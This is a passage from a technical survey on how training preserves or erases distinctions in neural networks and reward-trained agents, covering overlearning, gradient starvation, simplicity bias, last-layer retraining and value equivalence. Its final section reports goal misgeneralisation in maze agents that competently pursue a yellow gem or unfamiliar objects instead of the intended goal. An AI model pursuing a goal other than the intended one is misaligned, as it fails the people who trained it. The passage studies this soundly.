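Min and colleagues study training that continues indefinitely, under nearly the opposite assumption about the data. Their theorem assumes that inputs with the same label always point in broadly similar directions, and inputs with different labels in broadly opposite ones. When training starts from very small weights, the hidden states for each label end up on a single line. The hidden states of two inputs with the same label can still differ in how far along the line they lie, but every other difference between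 them disappears in the limit. Rescaling all the hidden states to the same length, as many networks do, would remove that remaining difference too. This result does not contradict what Yang and colleagues found for airplanes and dogs, because those images do not meet the theorem's condition.

Late training can also remove structure that appeared earlier. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, followed classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks learned to separate broad categories before the classes within them. Near the end of training, the relations between classes faded from the last layer, so that two breeds of cat would no longer be closer to each other than to a truck. Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels. The network first grouped the images into the ten real classes and later into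 the 20 labels, but when training ended, the two halves of a class were still somewhat closer to each other than to other classes.

### Differences an agent needs in order to act

The agent on the number line had to tell left from right even though goals on either side had the same value. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent can need a similar distinction when it has to remember something it can no longer see.

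Suppose an agent watches someone put a key in the left or right drawer of a desk, each equally often. Later it faces the closed desk, which looks the same either way, and can open one drawer to find the key. The reward for finding it is the same on either side. If the key has been moved to the other drawer 10% of the time, an agent that remembers the original drawer succeeds 90% of the time. An agent whose memory merges the two cases succeeds 50% of the time, whichever drawer it opens. Its *regret*, the share of the best possible success rate that it misses, is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%.

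In general, Nayebi proves that

regret ≥ q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

where γ is how far the odds are from 50–50 (0.4 in the example) and q is the probability that the agent faces a choice for which its memory has merged two histories that call for opposite bets. An agent with less regret than this must keep at least some of those histories apart. As in the maze with two corridors, the objective scores the difference through the agent's actions.

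### What capable agents must have learned

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind seem to offer a much broader guarantee. Both show that if an agent performs well across many situations, someone could work out the structure of its environment from its choices alone.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, whose quality depends on causally related variables. Their proof uses the points where the agent's best choice switches. For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether a machine part is faulty, without inspecting it. If 20% of parts are faulty, it should guess that the part is sound. Now suppose someone replaces a random share p of the parts with faulty ones and tells the agent what p is. The faulty share becomes p + 0.2(1 − p), which reaches 50% when p is 0.375.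 An observer who sees the agent switch its guess at 0.375 can calculate that 20% of the parts were originally faulty.

Richens and Everitt extend this to whole networks of causes. They assume the agent chooses optimally after every *local intervention* (a change to one variable that does not depend on the others) and after every random mixture of such changes. In almost all environments, its choices then determine the causal links and probabilities for every variable that influences its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. If the agent is slightly less than optimal, the causal model recovered from its choices has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak links.

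The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision does not change the variables that affect the utility. Diagnosis and classification fit the second assumption, but walking through a maze does not. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the proof to such tasks.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that do change their surroundings. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and eventually reach any other, and that each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and on every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error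 of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The observer asks the agent to choose between two incompatible goals, such as having an action produce a certain result at most k times in a series of attempts, or having it produce that result more than k times. The observer can roughly estimate how likely the result is from the value of k at which the agent changes its choice.

In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely on some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities from these agents with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

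Neither theorem guarantees that an agent represents any particular distinction. For a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1 when a result has a probability of 0.5. The error can be as large as 0.02 when the probability is 0.01, so the agent could treat that result as impossible without violating the bound. Richens and colleagues also prove that even an optimal agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities if it only pursues goals for the very next step.

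The theorem about causal models has a similar gap. Suppose a variable X changes how much Y varies but not its average, and the agent's expected utility depends only on that average. Changing X never changes the best decision, so we cannot tell from the agent's choices whether it represents X. This is why Richens and Everitt claim their result only for almost all environments.

Most reward-trained agents are also far less competent than assumed. A maze agent that learned to walk to yellow lines has not shown that it can reach any object on request. An agent that could reach either yellow or red gems on request would have to tell them apart, but training it to reach the requested gem would mean scoring the difference.

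Both theorems also recover their models from the agent's choices, not its activations. They do not show that a linear probe would find the same information, or that the agent uses it to plan.

Nayebi's later results relax several of these assumptions. They allow agents that choose at random and agents that cannot see the full state, and they limit average regret over a set of tests instead of regret on every test. But they also show that a set of tests can leave some distinctions open. An agent betting on whether an event will happen should make the same bet whether the event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so even perfect bets need not reveal the probability. To recover it, an observer has to offer the agent choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known odds. More generally, Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal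 states that its goals never test.

Nayebi also proves that two agents with almost no regret on the same tests must divide their histories the same way, if neither draws distinctions the tests don't require. The random colour trace and the separated airplanes and dogs suggest that trained networks often do draw unrequired distinctions. To perform well, a network must draw the distinctions the tests require, but it can also draw others.

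### Earlier and additional objectives

A distinction learned under one objective can survive training on another, as a small change to the colour example shows. In this version, v starts at (0, 0), so the random weights carry no information about colour. The network first learns to report colour through separate output weights, b = (0.8, −0.6). Gradient descent moves v along b until b·v equals 1, which leaves v at (0.8, −0.6). The network then learns to report shape through the original output weights, a = (0.6, 0.8). Since a·v is already zero, this second stage doesn't change v, and red and blue objects remain 2 apart in the hidden layer.

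How much survives depends on how much the two sets of output weights overlap. If the first stage had also used a, v would have become (0.6, 0.8), and training on shape would have removed it entirely. If it had used (1, 0), v would have become (1, 0), and the hidden states would have ended 1.6 apart, as in the original example. Training on both tasks at once, through a and b, would also leave the colours 2 apart, because colour would then be part of the objective.

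To tell which objective produced a trace, researchers need a copy of the network saved just before the last training stage. An untrained baseline is not enough, because it has been through neither stage. If a probe finds the distinction equally well in the saved copy, the last objective did not create it. The comparisons of language models before and after post-training used such copies.

### Overlearning

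Several of these explanations can apply to the same network, and they can be hard to tell apart. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) use *overlearning* to mean a network's tendency to learn to recognise attributes outside its training objective. They trained classifiers on seven datasets, then trained a second network to infer a different attribute from each classifier's last hidden layer.

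| Training task | Accuracy on the task | Attribute inferred | Accuracy from activations | Accuracy of guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from faces (UTKFace) | 90.4% | Race | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Gender, from faces (FaceScrub) | 98.8% | Which of 500 people | 33.7% | 1.4% |
| Indoor or outdoor, from photographs | 91.4% | Which of 365 types of scene | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| Author's age, from tweets | 76.2% | Which of 151 authors | 38.5% | 6.9% |
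| Review score, from Yelp reviews | 57.8% | Which of 137 authors | 33.1% | 15.9% |
| Mortality risk, from medical records | 84.3% | Age range | 32.5% | 16.0% |
| Identity, from photographs of heads | 77.3% | Whether two heads came from the same photograph | 88.0% | 68.5% |

Some of these attributes can be partly predicted from the label. In FaceScrub, for example, each person has one gender label, so guessing gender correctly rules out many of the 500 people. That could raise accuracy above 1.4%, but not to 33.7%.

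However, the table does not show that training put the information there. Song and Shmatikov compared their results with guessing, not with an untrained network. The second network also had two hidden layers, so it could have learned much of the distinction itself.

Another of their tests makes this concern more serious. They trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then tried to use them to infer race among faces of four races. They succeeded 60.8% to 62.0% of the time, almost as often as with the classifier trained on all races. The single-race classifiers had no racial differences to learn from, so the information came either from the random weights or from features useful for any face.

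Their experiments on reusing the networks give better evidence that training contributed. They gave each classifier new output layers, trained it further on a small set of examples labelled with the other attribute, and compared it with a similar network trained from scratch on the same examples. When the small set was 2% the size of the original, starting from the gender classifier improved the identification of people in FaceScrub by 7.0 percentage points, and starting from the age classifier improved the identification of tweet authors by 13.0 points.

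Song and Shmatikov conclude that the reused networks always did better, but in their own results for medical records, the reused networks did worse in three of five comparisons. The scene and head-photograph classifiers are also harder to interpret because their early layers were already trained on ImageNet. Some of the information found in them about scenes and photographs may come from that earlier objective.

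Song and Shmatikov suspect that varied training data encourage overlearning. They trained one gender classifier on photographs of 50 people and another on the same number of photographs of 500 people. The activations of the 50-person classifier stayed closer to those of the network before training. This fits their idea that a network needs more general features to handle more varied faces, though it doesn't show which attributes those features reveal.

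*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* also tests a way to suppress unwanted attributes, by adding a penalty during training whenever an opposing network could infer them. For the UTKFace gender classifier, this reduced the accuracy of inferring race from 62.2% to 53.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy on gender. The researchers then trained another network to recognise race from labelled faces, and learned a transformation that made the suppressed activations resemble that network's. The transformation raised the accuracy of inferring race to 59.4%, so the penalty had mostly made the information harder to read without removing it.

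## When training removes a distinction or never forms it

Song and Shmatikov designed their penalty to hide one attribute, but ordinary training can also weaken a distinction that the network represented at the start, even when nobody has targeted it. Training can also fail to form a distinction that would have improved the network's predictions.

### Weight decay in the linear example

The two-activation network from the previous section ended with colour weights v = (0.64, −0.48). Red and blue triangles stayed 1.6 apart in its hidden layer because the loss had no gradient that could move them closer.

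Weight decay supplies one. It adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖v‖² to the loss, and the same for the shape weights, where λ is the decay rate. The gradient of this penalty is λv, so v shrinks in proportion to its current size:

v(t) = v(0) · e^(−λt)

Time t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, so 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 give t = 300. With λ = 0.01, the gap between the colours is multiplied by e^(−3), or about 0.05, and falls from 1.6 to about 0.08. The same decay shrinks the shape weights, but the loss counteracts it. The two effects balance when 2(1 − a·u) = 0.01 × a·u, so the output for a triangle settles at 0.995 instead of 1.

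If nothing else varies along the colour direction, a linear probe can still read colour perfectly across a gap of 0.08, because it can multiply the small difference by a large weight. If the hidden states also vary randomly along that direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy depends on the size of the gap. At the original gap, the midpoint between the colours is eight standard deviations from each, and a probe would almost never be wrong. At a gap of 0.08, the midpoint is only 0.4 standard deviations from each, and the best probe is right about 66% of the time. After another 300 units of time, the gap is 0.004 and accuracy is about 51%. A larger weight doesn't help, because it amplifies the noise as much as the colour difference.

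Weight decay can make colour unreadable only if the noise doesn't shrink along with it. Noise from other unused features of the input, such as lighting, shrinks at the same rate, so colour stays as readable as before.

### Interference in a crowded layer

Colour survived in the original example because it lay along a direction that did not affect the output. A layer with few activations and many outputs may have no such direction.

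Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a tiny autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input listed 16 features, each present 10% of the time. The hidden layer had only four activations, so the features had to share directions. The researchers gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions. They then trained the network to keep its output for B near zero while still reconstructing the other 15 features.

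They first froze the weights leading into the hidden layer and measured how well B's output detected B by its AUROC, the probability that the output is higher for a random input containing B than for one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Suppression brought the AUROC to 0.505, but training had mostly just lowered B's bias, a constant added before the network replaces negative values with zero. Restoring the old bias raised the AUROC to 0.815. Because the frozen weights guaranteed that B would survive in the hidden layer, this result shows only that a usable signal can remain in the network when the output is silent.

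When the researchers also let the incoming weights change, the length of B's weights fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. To find the cause, they trained only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's output, and B's weights still shrank to 0.0025. When they set B to zero in every input, the weights stayed at exactly 0.2.

The explanation is that B was independent of the other features, so whatever it added to the hidden layer could only disturb their reconstruction. Samanta and colleagues show that, with the rest of the network fixed, this disturbance adds

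(σ² / n) · vᵀHv

to the loss, where v is B's contribution to the hidden layer, σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of features, and H describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each hidden direction. Gradient descent shrinks the parts of v that those outputs respond to and leaves the rest alone. The term (a·v)² in the colour example is the same thing with a single output. One output can read only one direction out of two, but 15 outputs reading four activations will usually leave no direction unread.

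Even this did not erase B completely. A linear probe was near chance, with an AUROC of 0.508, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees reached 0.718, compared with 0.931 before training. When the researchers added noise equal to 10% of the original size of the activations, the flexible probe fell to 0.506. These runs used no weight decay, so interference alone can produce a small, fragile trace like the one in the linear example. But the network is far smaller than any practical one, and its features are independent by design. In photographs, colour often helps to predict other things, which would reduce the pressure on a network to discard it.

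### The dispute over compression

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked how much information each layer T carried about the label, I(T; Y), and about the input, I(T; X), during training. Both rose quickly at first. Then I(T; X) fell slowly for most of the remaining time, which they interpreted as the network discarding details that did not help it predict the label. They argued that this compression explains why networks generalise. If all networks did this, few distinctions that the training objective does not score would remain after a long training run.

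Measuring how much information a network discards is difficult because most networks compute a fixed function of their input, so two inputs can still be distinguished if their activations differ at all. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) calls the information bottleneck framework ill-posed for some networks. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted activations into bins and treated values in the same bin as identical, which gave them a measure that could fall. Their networks mainly used tanh, a function that flattens out towards −1 and 1. Sums of 3 and 4 become 0.995 and 0.999, which would usually share a bin. As the weights grow during training, more activations move close to −1 or 1, and the measured information falls.

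Saxe and colleagues made this objection in 2018. They saw compression with activation functions that flatten out at both ends, but usually not with the common ReLU function, which only replaces negative values with zero. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that this refutes the claim that all networks go through a compression phase, but does not rule out compression altogether. Saxe and colleagues also found that networks compress the task-irrelevant part of an input while they learn the relevant part, rather than in a separate later phase.

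Later measurements still do not support the general claim. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) added noise to each layer to make the information well defined, and found no clear large-scale compression phase. The number of fitting and compression phases seemed to differ between layers. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites work by Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen that observed compression consistently only in the output layer, where information beyond the label is least useful for classification. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, calls the evidence inconsistent.

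### Partial suppression in image classifiers

Probes for particular properties avoid the difficulty of measuring all the information in a layer at once. Hermann and Lampinen used them to compare networks before and after training. Besides their coloured and textured shapes, they used images of a large letter made of many small copies of a different letter, such as an H made of S's, and called the large letter the shape and the small one the texture. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one property while the others varied independently of it.

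Before training, probes could decode colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from the last of AlexNet's convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. Shape was harder to decode, and texture was the hardest. With the letter images, probes on that AlexNet layer identified both shape and texture more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. For probes on ResNet-50, the figure was about 25%.

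Training made the property a network was trained on more decodable wherever it was not already perfectly decodable. It made the other properties less decodable, though still above chance, so training partly suppresses what the task doesn't need. Hermann and Lampinen used mild weight decay throughout, so their results cannot separate the effect of weight decay from that of interference. They also compared whole patterns of activations and found that a network trained on one property resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on a different property.

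They then made two properties predict the label equally well, for example by making every triangle red, and probed the networks with images in which the properties varied independently. When shape and colour were linked, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape much less so. When shape and texture were linked, shape was easier to decode. The property that was easier to decode after training was always the one that had been easier to decode from the untrained network.

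The losing property was sometimes harder to read from the trained network than from an untrained one with random weights, even though it predicted every training label correctly. This happened to shape in two of AlexNet's layers and in ResNet-50 when shape was competing with colour, and to texture in one of AlexNet's layers when texture was competing with shape.

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on labels that only one property predicted perfectly. A second property, partly correlated with the first, was generally no easier to decode than in an untrained network, and sometimes harder, until the two matched 90% of the time. Below that point, its decodability stayed about the same as the correlation grew stronger, although Hermann and Lampinen had expected it to rise.

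In a separate experiment, a network could use two features to predict the label of a string of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature but not the hard one, which depended on whether two particular digits were equal. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature agreed only 80% of the time.

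Probes could find the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more flexible probes did little better. Yet probes could recover a single input digit about 80% of the time, even when the digit was in the half of the input that did not predict the label. The network had kept much of the information needed to compute the hard feature but had not computed it, which differs from losing a trace of the feature that was already there.

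### Starved gradients and simple features

A network can fail to learn a useful feature because it has already learned another one. For a task with two labels, let m be the network's score in favour of the correct label. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient pushes m upwards with a strength of 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0. Suppose colour and shape both predict the label, but the network learns colour first and colour alone raises m to 5. The strength falls to 0.0067, which leaves a training signal for shape about 75 times weaker than at m = 0.

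*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, describing how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated it with two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, only a curved boundary could separate the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learned one. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network learned the line and ignored the points' vertical position, even though using both coordinates would have left a wider margin.

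Longer training, a different architecture and weight decay all failed to bring back the curve. Weight decay shrinks weights that aren't needed to lower the loss, so it doesn't push the network to learn a second feature once the first is enough. Penalizing large outputs did help, because it stops one strong feature from raising the score so far that the gradient disappears.

Pezeshki and colleagues also prove that when two coupled features differ in strength, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The theorem assumes a simplified network whose output is linear in its weights throughout training.

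Starvation explains how the first feature a network learns holds back the second, but not which feature it learns first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue that it learns the simpler one first. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with that feature alone. In one of their datasets, each image has a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, so the digit and the vehicle predict the label equally well. To see which one a trained network used, they shuffled only the digits among the test images, then only the vehicles. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles changed almost nothing.

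In one synthetic dataset, networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, even though it allowed at most 95% accuracy and each of the complex features allowed 100%. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had shown such extreme cases on partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

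### Retraining the last layer

Shuffling shows which features affect the output, but not whether the hidden layers encode information about the vehicles. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for this kind of information and often found it.

One of their tests used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The label is the type of bird, and in training about 95% of birds appear on the matching background. A ResNet-50 trained on these images was 73.8% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. A second network, trained with no mismatched backgrounds, was only 38.4% accurate on its worst combination. But on images of birds against plain grey, the two networks scored 93.7% and 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds.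 Both had learned to recognise the birds, even though the background often decided the output.

These networks had first trained on ImageNet, which has labels for many kinds of bird, so that earlier objective may have supplied the distinction. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a 0 or 1 on top and a harder picture below. When the digit always matched the label, the networks followed it every time and scored 0% on the worst combination. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer could still tell 7s from 9s and coats from dresses in the lower picture with high accuracy, but it was less accurate with cars and trucks. When the digit was wrong in just 1% of training images, the probe was almost as accurate on all three kinds of picture as a network trained on the lower picture alone.

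To make a network act on the neglected feature, the researchers froze every layer except the last and fitted new output weights on a small set of images in which the misleading link did not hold. This amounts to using a linear probe as the output, so it can succeed only if the feature is already linearly decodable.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, help to explain why a few exceptions make such a difference. They studied an easy feature that agrees with the label in a share λ of the examples (not the decay rate λ above) and a harder one that always agrees. Suppose the network has learned the easy feature and has the right amount of confidence in it. On the examples where the easy feature is right, a share λ, the remaining error in the network's probability is 1 − λ. On the others, a share 1 − λ, it is λ. The total push towards the hard feature is therefore 2λ(1 − λ). Without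 the easy feature it would have been 0.5, so the ratio is

4λ(1 − λ)

At λ = 0.95 the hard feature gets 19% of its normal gradient, and at λ = 0.99 it gets about 4%. At λ = 1 it gets none once the network is completely confident. In experiments with unlimited new examples, Qiu and colleagues found that a network learned the hard feature perfectly even at λ = 0.99, but much more slowly. They also found that largely separate groups of neurons handled the two features, and that retraining the last layer worked mostly by reducing the output weights of the easy feature's neurons.

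Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show where the method breaks down. In their theory, a narrow linear network predicts a number from two features. One is a core feature, which will still be valid later, and the other is a spurious feature, which will not. The core feature predicts the training labels with noise of variance η_c², and the spurious one with noise of variance η_s². To minimise the training loss, the network gives the core feature a share

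α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

of the weight. If the variances are 0.01 for the core feature and 0.09 for the spurious one, α is 0.9, and retraining the last layer works well. If they are the other way round, α is 0.1. Retraining must then amplify the core feature about tenfold, and because the hidden layer mixes the two features, this also amplifies the noise from the spurious one.

Ye and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the Waterbirds labels, so that the bird no longer predicted the label perfectly. They fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 before and after training it on Waterbirds. With no labels flipped, training on Waterbirds improved accuracy on the worst group by 1.8 percentage points. With 10% flipped, it reduced that accuracy by 5.5 points. The background, which was wrong only 5% of the time, then predicted the label better than the bird did, and training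 damaged a distinction the network already had. The researchers prevented most of this damage by freezing features extracted without labels from the ImageNet network and training other features alongside them. With 10% of labels flipped, this gave 92.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training.

Most of these findings fit together if a network develops a feature only while that feature can still reduce the training error. In the original Waterbirds dataset, the background predicts the wrong label for one image in twenty, and recognising the bird corrects those errors. With 10% of the labels flipped, the bird predicts the label less reliably than the background does, and minimising the loss gives it less weight. When a simple feature predicts every label, a harder one has to develop before fitting the simple one shrinks the gradient to almost nothing. Coats and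 dresses may be easy enough to tell apart in that time, while cars and trucks are not.

The results hardest to fit into this account are those where networks relied on a less reliable feature instead of a more reliable one, as in Shah and colleagues' synthetic data and Hermann and Lampinen's binary strings. One possible reason is that a network can also remove its remaining errors by memorising the examples it gets wrong. Hermann and Lampinen trained on only 256 strings, whereas Qiu and colleagues trained on unlimited examples, so their networks had no fixed set to memorise.

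### Lost distinctions in agents

An agent trained by reward can have good reason to merge states. Some agents learn a model of their environment, which predicts the reward r and the next state s′, and use it to plan. Grimm and colleagues proposed in 2020 that such a model doesn't need to describe the environment accurately if it gives the same values. Two models are *value-equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions v if both give the same expected value of

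r + γ·v(s′)

from every state, for every policy and every v in the sets.

Suppose opening a door gives no reward and leads to a blue room 30% of the time and a green room 70% of the time, and both rooms are worth 5. Ignoring the discount γ, a model that always predicts the blue room gives the right value of 5, so it can drop the difference between the rooms. Now suppose the model must also give the right value under a second value function, in which the blue room is still worth 5 but the green room is worth only 2. Opening the door is then worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9, but the simplified model still gives 5, so it can no longer drop the difference. In general, the more value functions and policies a model must handle, the fewer distinctions it can drop.

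MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari games, learns a model like this. The model predicts rewards, values and moves, and its loss has no term for reconstructing the screen. Because it predicts moves as well as values, it still has to separate cases that have equal values but need opposite actions, like the goals to the left and right on the number line.

Value equivalence determines which distinctions a model can drop without performing worse. Whether training drops them depends on pressures such as weight decay and interference.

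Reinforcement learning can also remove distinctions, because the values a network has to predict change as the agent improves. In a game where the agent almost never scores at first, nearly every early target is zero. The network can fit those targets by giving every state the same output, but it may then lose distinctions between states that it will need once the agent starts to score. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney reported in 2022 that networks trained on a succession of targets become slower to fit new ones, and that the effect is worst where rewards are rare. They reduced the problem by giving the network extra outputs and penalising it when those outputs drifted from their starting values, which in effect preserves some of the distinctions present in the network at random initialisation.

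Kumar and colleagues had found a related decline in 2020. They measured the *effective rank* of a layer, the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the total strength of its activations across states. If four directions have strengths of 10, 5, 0.05 and 0.05, the first two account for 99.3% of the total, so the effective rank is 2. In agents that learn values partly from their own earlier estimates, the effective rank tended to fall during training, often together with performance. Neither group probed for particular distinctions, and a low effective rank does not prove that any were lost. The two directions with a strength of 0.05 could still carry a trace of a distinction, as with the colours at a gap of 0.08.

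### Conditions for survival and loss

| Condition | Favours survival | Favours loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Large | Small |
| Weight decay | Weak, or training is short | Strong, and training is long |
| Space in the layer | Many activations, few outputs | Few activations, many outputs |
| Form of the distinction | Easy to read from the untrained network | Needs several steps of computation |
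| Competing feature | Gets some training labels wrong | Simpler, and gets every label right |
| Noise in the labels | The distinction predicts them better than its competitor | The competitor predicts them better |
| An agent's tasks | Many goals that need the distinction | One goal, with rare rewards |

These conditions can have opposite effects. Colour was the easiest property to read from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, yet training on another property still made colour harder to read.

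It is also uncertain whether a network will keep a feature that was useful early in training but is no longer needed. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, an easy feature that agreed with the label in about 60% of examples gradually faded as the network learned the hard one. When the agreement was high, the easy feature remained decodable long after the network had learned the hard one, even with a penalty on the weights. A network never gives an answer a probability of exactly 1, so a feature that usually agrees with the label can still lower the loss a little by increasing the network's confidence.

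## What reward-trained agents represent and what they pursue

A classifier gives one answer per image, so researchers can test what it relies on by changing the image and checking the label. An agent makes a series of moves, which observers tend to summarize as a goal, such as "it is after the yellow thing". Several goals usually fit the rewards the agent received in training, and the features it represents may not correspond neatly to any of them.

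### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent on yellow lines, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

The agent still navigated competently, apart from sometimes getting stuck in a corner. Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The agent's behaviour fits this definition if its designers wanted it to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow objects.

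The result shows that some difference between the two objects affects the agent's moves, but it doesn't show what the activations contain. The agent would walk to the gem if it had a colour detector and no shape detector, if it had both but chose by colour, or if it responded to some property of the image that people would not call colour or shape.

### What counts as yellow

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives reasons to take the last possibility seriously. It reports that the game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. This made lines vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so the original agent may have favoured the gem partly because the gem was visible more often.

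The researchers therefore built a simpler version, with small mazes, no dead ends, pure colours and objects that stay visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference.

When the line was green instead of red, many agents now chose it over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. This is hard to explain if the agents seek yellow, since green is no more yellow than red.

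The explanation lies in how a computer stores each pixel of an image, as three numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is (255, 255, 0), pure red is (255, 0, 0) and pure green is (0, 255, 0). A yellow line is equally bright in the red and green channels, so an agent can find it through either one and earn the same reward. An agent that relies on the red channel has trouble seeing a green line and goes to the gem, while one that relies on the green channel can see both objects.

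That second kind of agent tends to choose the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the behaviour mainly to the choice of channel, but the gem and the line are equally bright in the green channel, so the agent may well be choosing between them by shape.

To test the explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and offered each a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents' choices between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line, a fairly strong relationship but weaker than the researchers expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which reliance on a single channel cannot explain.

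Rare agents can differ even more. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A finding about one trained agent may therefore not hold for another with the same design and rewards but a different random seed.

### Preferences among unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young varied the goals instead of the seeds. Their agents see pictures of an 8 × 8 maze, and each training goal is a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each of these 12 objects. They then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, producing 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108. For a later part of the study, they added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained an object that gave no reward.

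For the tests, the researchers added the colour green and two more shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested each agent on each pair 100 times and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

If an agent's choices are coherent, a single score for each object should be enough to predict them. Brown and Young assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B is

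1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose the scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The agent should choose A over B, and B over C, 73% of the time. It should therefore choose A over C 88% of the time, and an agent that usually chose C over A would break the pattern.

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each of the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of these remaining pairs, excluding those where the choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The reward did not constrain these choices, so training did not have to produce an ordering this consistent.

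A consistent ordering is only modest evidence of a goal. A network would also rank the objects consistently if it responded more strongly to some patterns of pixels than to others and moved towards the pattern that produced the strongest response, without representing any outcome that its moves are meant to bring about.

The agents generally followed shape more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. An agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature, and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

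Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal. Brown and Young used a different network design, larger images and different objects, and their agents did not have to cope with lines that disappeared half the time. Together, the two results do not support a general rule that agents prefer either colour or shape.

An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When both goals were red, training on the second strengthened the preference for red and produced only a weak preference for the new shape. The agent could already find the second goal by its colour, so training had little to correct, much as in gradient starvation.

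### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It gives each object a value

v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features, w is a set of ten latent variables, and S is a matrix that stays the same for all agents. The latent variables change during training. S determines how quickly each feature gains value, and how far training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. If a maze contains objects a and b, the model gives the probability of reaching a first as

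e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

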